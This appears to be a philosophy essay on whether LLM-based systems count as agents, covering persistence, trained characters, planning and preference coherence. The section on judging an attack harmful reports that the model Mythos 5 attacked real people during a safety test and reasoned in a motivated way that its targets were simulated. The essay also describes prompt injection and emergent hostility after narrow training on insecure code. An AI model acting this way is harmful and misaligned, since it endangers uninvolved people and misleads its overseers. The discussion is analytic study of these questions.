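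It is hard to treat a single chip as the agent, even though it has a definite location, because providers often spread one conversation over many chips, and one chip usually works on many conversations at once. For example, if chips in one data centre found a fare to Lisbon and chips in another paid for it, no single chip carried out the whole booking.

Chalmers prefers to identify the LLM interlocutor with something virtual. The blog post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his example of an online shopping cart, which many computers around the world jointly maintain. People still consider the cart real, and a conversation might likewise be one thing that runs in many places.

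Jonathan Birch uses the term "persisting interlocutor illusion" for the impression that a single agent is present throughout a conversation with a language model. He compares the conversation to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor reads the patient's notes, but they are still different doctors. Birch thinks the steps of the conversation are also separate events, connected by little more than the transcript.

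Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections between processing steps are much richer than the transcript. As a network processes each token, it stores internal results that later steps can use. In Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, the step after the first 100 tokens draws on 64,000 of these connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

When a conversation moves to another server, the software usually has to rebuild these stored results from the transcript. But the same weights reading the same text produce almost exactly the same results, so the new doctor in Birch's story would be a near-perfect copy of the old one and would have relived every appointment. Birch could still deny that this preserves a stream of consciousness. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) similarly objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. For agency,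 though, it matters more that the system's aims and what it has read continue to guide what it does, and they still do after the results are rebuilt.

The case is harder when the model changes, as when the provider uses a cheap model to compare fares and a stronger one to pay. For Chalmers, we talk to a "thread", a chain of stretches, each taking over the conversation from the one before, so a single quasi-agent books the flight. Beckmann and Butlin would say there are two minds in succession, because the second model can't use the first one's stored results and has to form its own from the words alone. For example, the first model may have taken "before noon" to mean noon in Lisbon without writing this down, and the second may take it to mean noon at home.

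Even if Beckmann and Butlin are right about minds, the thread may still be what booked the flight. The handoff looks like one clerk passing a file to another, and two clerks can book one flight together.

### The trained character

A language model can write as a pirate or a physician, but developers train it to write mostly as a helpful assistant. A traveller who uses it to book a flight would naturally say that the assistant booked it. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the idea that such characters have minds and persist over time, rather than existing only in the user's imagination. They treat the underlying model as merely the system that simulates the characters.

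Researchers have identified some of the internal activity underlying these characters. Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. In Gemma 2, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the most important dimension ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian and teacher, to roles such as ghost and demon. Moving a model along this dimension changed what it said about itself. Llama 3.3, while playing an engineer, said when asked that it was a large language model, but denied this when the researchers moved it away from the assistant end.

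Narrow training can also change a model's whole character. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give violent advice and express hostility to humans on unrelated subjects. If a model's habits were independent, training one bad habit should have left the others unchanged. So the traits seem to be connected, which is a kind of integration. The result doesn't show that the system's parts work together when it performs a particular task.

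Beckmann and Butlin consider two ways a character could be a mind. The character might be a single mind across all the conversations in which it appears. But then the assistant would be pursuing the last seat for both travellers, just as the weights would. Alternatively, each stretch of a conversation in which one character is active might be a separate mind.

Interruptions are a problem for the second version. In a small experiment with the model Qwen 3, Beckmann and Butlin found that the pattern for the current character was active while the model wrote its replies but not while it read the user's messages. The stored results seem to carry the character across these gaps. After Qwen had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine" in one conversation, they altered only the stored results from its earlier replies, by about 15%. When asked who it was, the altered model called itself a language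 model in all ten trials, while the unaltered model called itself a ghost in all ten.

Suppose the traveller gets into a long discussion of consciousness with the booking agent, and the agent drifts out of its assistant character before it pays. It would be odd to say that one agent found the fare and another bought it. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but few people think he ceased to exist. They say the cases differ because Gage kept his body, whereas a language model has no body to make it the same individual. That weakens the comparison, but the new character still has the deadline, the list of fares and the unfinished task, and for the purposes of action these seem more important than the change in manner.

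### The loop and the team

A conversation cannot pay for a ticket by itself, because it depends on the rest of the loop to carry out its requests. If mindless parts can make up a person, they don't by themselves prevent this loop of model, browser and ordinary code from being an agent. To answer the objection that this seems strange, List quotes Daniel Dennett's description of a human being as about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism.

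It is hard to say where a booking agent's loop ends. The airline's website is no more a part of the agent than a shop is part of the shopper. A file of notes that the system writes for itself is much more like a part, because it exists to serve the system's task. The payment service is more like an outside provider than a part, because it serves millions of other customers.

The conversation and the loop need not be competing candidates for the agent. A woman's intention to buy milk depends on her brain, but it is the woman who walks to the shop. Similarly, the conversation contains the goal of getting someone to Lisbon, and the loop as a whole carries it out. A loop organised around one continuing thread is probably the best candidate for the agent, since it keeps the aim, the information and the means together. Unless the software saves something for next time, this agent would be short-lived,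 beginning with the traveller's request and ending with the receipt.

Developers also divide work among teams of agents. Chai and Railton describe systems in which specialised agents delegate tasks and give each other feedback, and they treat as an open question whether cooperation produces abilities that no member has alone. For example, one agent might search for flights, another check the traveller's calendar and a third pay. They may run on the same weights and have the same character, but each has its own conversation and has only the information the others send it. As with divided brains and octopus arms, whether the team is one agent depends a lot on what information its parts exchange.

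Chai and Railton compare AI agents to corporations. A corporation can outlive all its members, own property that none of them owns and pay fines for breaking the law, all without a unified mind. They think that AI agents also lack a unified self, and that the law could still hold them accountable. On this model, a team of AI agents could itself be an agent, but not merely because its members' work adds up. If the agent managing the calendar learns that a meeting in Lisbon has moved to Monday, and the agent handling payments still buys a ticket for Friday, the team isn't using what it has learned.

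Authorship raises the same question about who acted. Suppose a team of a thousand agents proves a theorem. The company that ran them could list itself or its model as the author. The model's name could refer to the weights or to the character, but hardly to any one conversation. An author takes responsibility for a proof as well as credit for finding it, so the name on the paper wouldn't settle which of these found the proof.

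### Planning a rhyme

If a system is pursuing a goal, its present steps should depend on where it is heading. It isn't obvious that this could be true of a model that produces one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

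The researchers then altered this pattern to see whether it had any effect. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

Beckmann and Butlin point out that the pattern has several essential features of an intention. It forms before the words it brings about, directs the choice of those words and causes the result it represents. Causal theorists respond to the climber example by requiring that an intention guide the action, and the pattern also meets this requirement, because a new target leads the model to choose new means. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the common objection that a language model can't aim at anything beyond the next token.

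Making a booking takes many more steps than writing a line of verse, and the system has to wait for websites between steps. Some of its longer plans may exist only as text that the model rereads at each step. That text would still be a plan, as a shopping list is, but the rhyming experiment doesn't show how well such a plan controls what the system does. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a small, old model. Later systems carry out tasks that would take a skilled person a day. They could hardly do this without some sort of planning, but researchers understand less about how those plans work internally.

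### Coherent preferences

An agent's preferences should also be consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a score for each outcome that would predict the choices. No scores can predict all the choices of a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A would have to score higher than itself. The scores they found predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that values of a sort emerge as models grow.

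In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the stated and implicit preferences of leading models and found that both were highly unstable when the format of the questions changed.

Both findings can be true. Mazeika and colleagues showed the models each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, the combined result is an even split, which the scores represent as indifference. So the scores can describe a model's average choices well even if the wording affects each choice. But the booking agent normally chooses once, from one list. If it would have bought a different ticket with the fares in another order, its consistency on average is of little benefit to the traveller.

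People's preferences shift with wording too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, 22% chose it. Nobody infers from this that the participants weren't agents. Some inconsistency is compatible with agency, but it counts against agency when it is so widespread that attributing preferences no longer helps to explain anything.

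Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from treating several characters as one subject. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern inside a model that tracks how much it favours a task. When the model was in its usual assistant character, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on a malicious character, the pattern became strong for phishing. There may be no good answer to what "the model" prefers, even if there is one to what the assistant prefers.

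Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman suggest that a language model in a particular conversation wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever the prompt asks for. This fits the booking agent fairly well. Its helpfulness comes from training and appears in every conversation, while its interest in landing before noon lasts only for the current conversation. A human travel agent's preferences have a similar structure, since she cares about getting to Lisbon only while she has a client who wants to go there.

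### Judging an attack harmful and carrying it out

A more worrying failure of integration became public in 2026. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then simulated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they gave the model a summary of its actions so far, and either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful.

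Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

Human beings also act against their own judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will. In Davidson's example, a man has just settled down in bed when he realises that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. He is being irrational, but he is acting intentionally. So Mythos 5 could still have been acting intentionally even though what it did didn't match what it said.

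The comparison isn't exact, because the man in bed makes his judgement and acts against it within a single stream of thought, whereas Mythos 5 gave its answer in one continuation of the conversation and attacked in another. If each continuation is a separate agent, then one made the judgement, another carried out the attack, and neither was weak-willed. If the agent is the character or the weights, the same agent did both. The experiment shows that the model could recognise the harm, but not that it was acting against its own judgement at the time.

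While attacking, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The Indian Express reports that its mistaken justifications never favoured the conclusion that the targets were real, and that the Institute calls this motivated reasoning. Ordinary confusion should produce errors in both directions, so this pattern suggests that the model's goal was influencing its conclusions, much as a smoker's wish to keep smoking can lead him to decide that the studies of lung cancer don't apply to him. This is closer to self-deception than to weakness of will. The goal and the reasoning do work together in such a case, but the goal controls reasoning that should be able to change it.

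The researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks didn't fall. By List's test of causal control, information about who would suffer made no detectable difference to what the model did. A weak-willed person's better judgement usually has some effect, if only hesitation or regret. It is therefore reasonable to say that Mythos 5 was trying to complete its task, and that any views it had about harm played little part in its reasons.

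### Whether the loop has executive functions

The booking agent has a counterpart to each executive function in Bianchi's account (working memory, inhibition and cognitive flexibility), but some counterparts are closer than others.

The text that accumulates during a task holds everything the system has read, whether or not it is relevant, so it is not much like working memory. The network's attention mechanism is closer. At each step, it compares what is needed at the current token with the stored results from earlier tokens and retrieves the best matches. The rhyming experiment shows that such a result can stay in use and direct a series of later choices, much as a mental picture of a robin directs a search for robins.

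An experimenter could test inhibition by adding a line to the airline's page that tells any AI reading it to buy the premium fare. Language models have often followed such planted instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A system that follows them has been diverted by something irrelevant to its task. People with poor inhibition are also easily diverted, but they still act, so failing this test would show weak integration rather than none.

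Whether error correction supports the claim that an AI system as a whole is changing its plan depends on which part of the loop makes the correction. If a line of ordinary code repeats a request whenever a website doesn't respond, the correction is more like a knee reflex and doesn't support the claim. If the model reads the error message, works out that the fare is no longer available and tries another airline, the correction does support it, because the system's goal, earlier findings and tools all contribute to what happens next.

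Chai and Railton observe that most current AI agents already have components for reasoning, planning, memory and tool use, and that researchers are now concentrating on integrating them. These components therefore do much of what executive functions do, but Bianchi's condition also requires an executive system that coordinates the other systems.

The patterns that control a model's character may be the closest thing to an executive system that anyone has found inside a network. According to Beckmann and Butlin, these patterns determine which of its learned abilities and responses a model uses. Researchers can redirect a model by changing the patterns in its middle layers, but the same change has almost no effect in the late layers, as if the selection had already happened by then. In humans, selecting abilities is part of cognitive flexibility. But a setting for "helpful assistant" is more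 like a temperament than control over a particular task, since it stays the same whether the assistant is comparing fares or filling in a form. There is therefore better evidence that current systems perform executive functions than that they contain an executive system.

### Adding a body

Chai and Railton distinguish digital agents, which work entirely with software, from embodied agents such as robots and self-driving cars. Some systems fall between the two, such as smart glasses that watch the wearer cook and give instructions while the wearer does the physical work.

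Chai and Railton's main example of an embodied agent is a household robot that keeps a kitchen stocked. It has to learn what the family eats, open the fridge, move a jar blocking its view, read the dates on packets, order what is missing and put the delivery away. They argue that this involves more complex reasoning and planning than answering people's questions, because the robot must keep revising its plans and movements to fit new information about the kitchen and its own body.

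A body would make it easier to say what the agent is. A kitchen robot is in one place, and its arm can't reach for the milk and the eggs at the same moment, so it has to resolve any conflict between its goals before it moves. A language model can pursue incompatible goals in two conversations, and nothing forces it to choose between them. The robot would also have the motor system that Hyman's condition mentions, and something we would naturally call its body, as Steward requires.

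List cites Keith Farnsworth's view that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that they aren't "Kantian wholes". These are things, such as organisms, whose parts exist for the sake of the whole and by means of it. A robot built from factory-made parts is not a whole of that kind, however well it moves.

Having one body doesn't guarantee one agent. Two conversations could control the same robot arm, with one trying to keep the kitchen quiet and the other trying to run the blender. Sharing the arm would make this conflict obvious but wouldn't resolve it. A single model in a data centre could also run every household robot in the street, with a separate conversation for each robot or one conversation shared by all of them.

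Integration does not require a body either, as the example of doing a sum silently suggests. A robot is a harder test of whether perception, memory and planning work together, and many robots divide these between the machine and a distant computer. If a robot whose planning is done remotely lost its connection while crossing a kitchen to fetch milk, the machine might stay upright, but it would no longer be looking for the milk.
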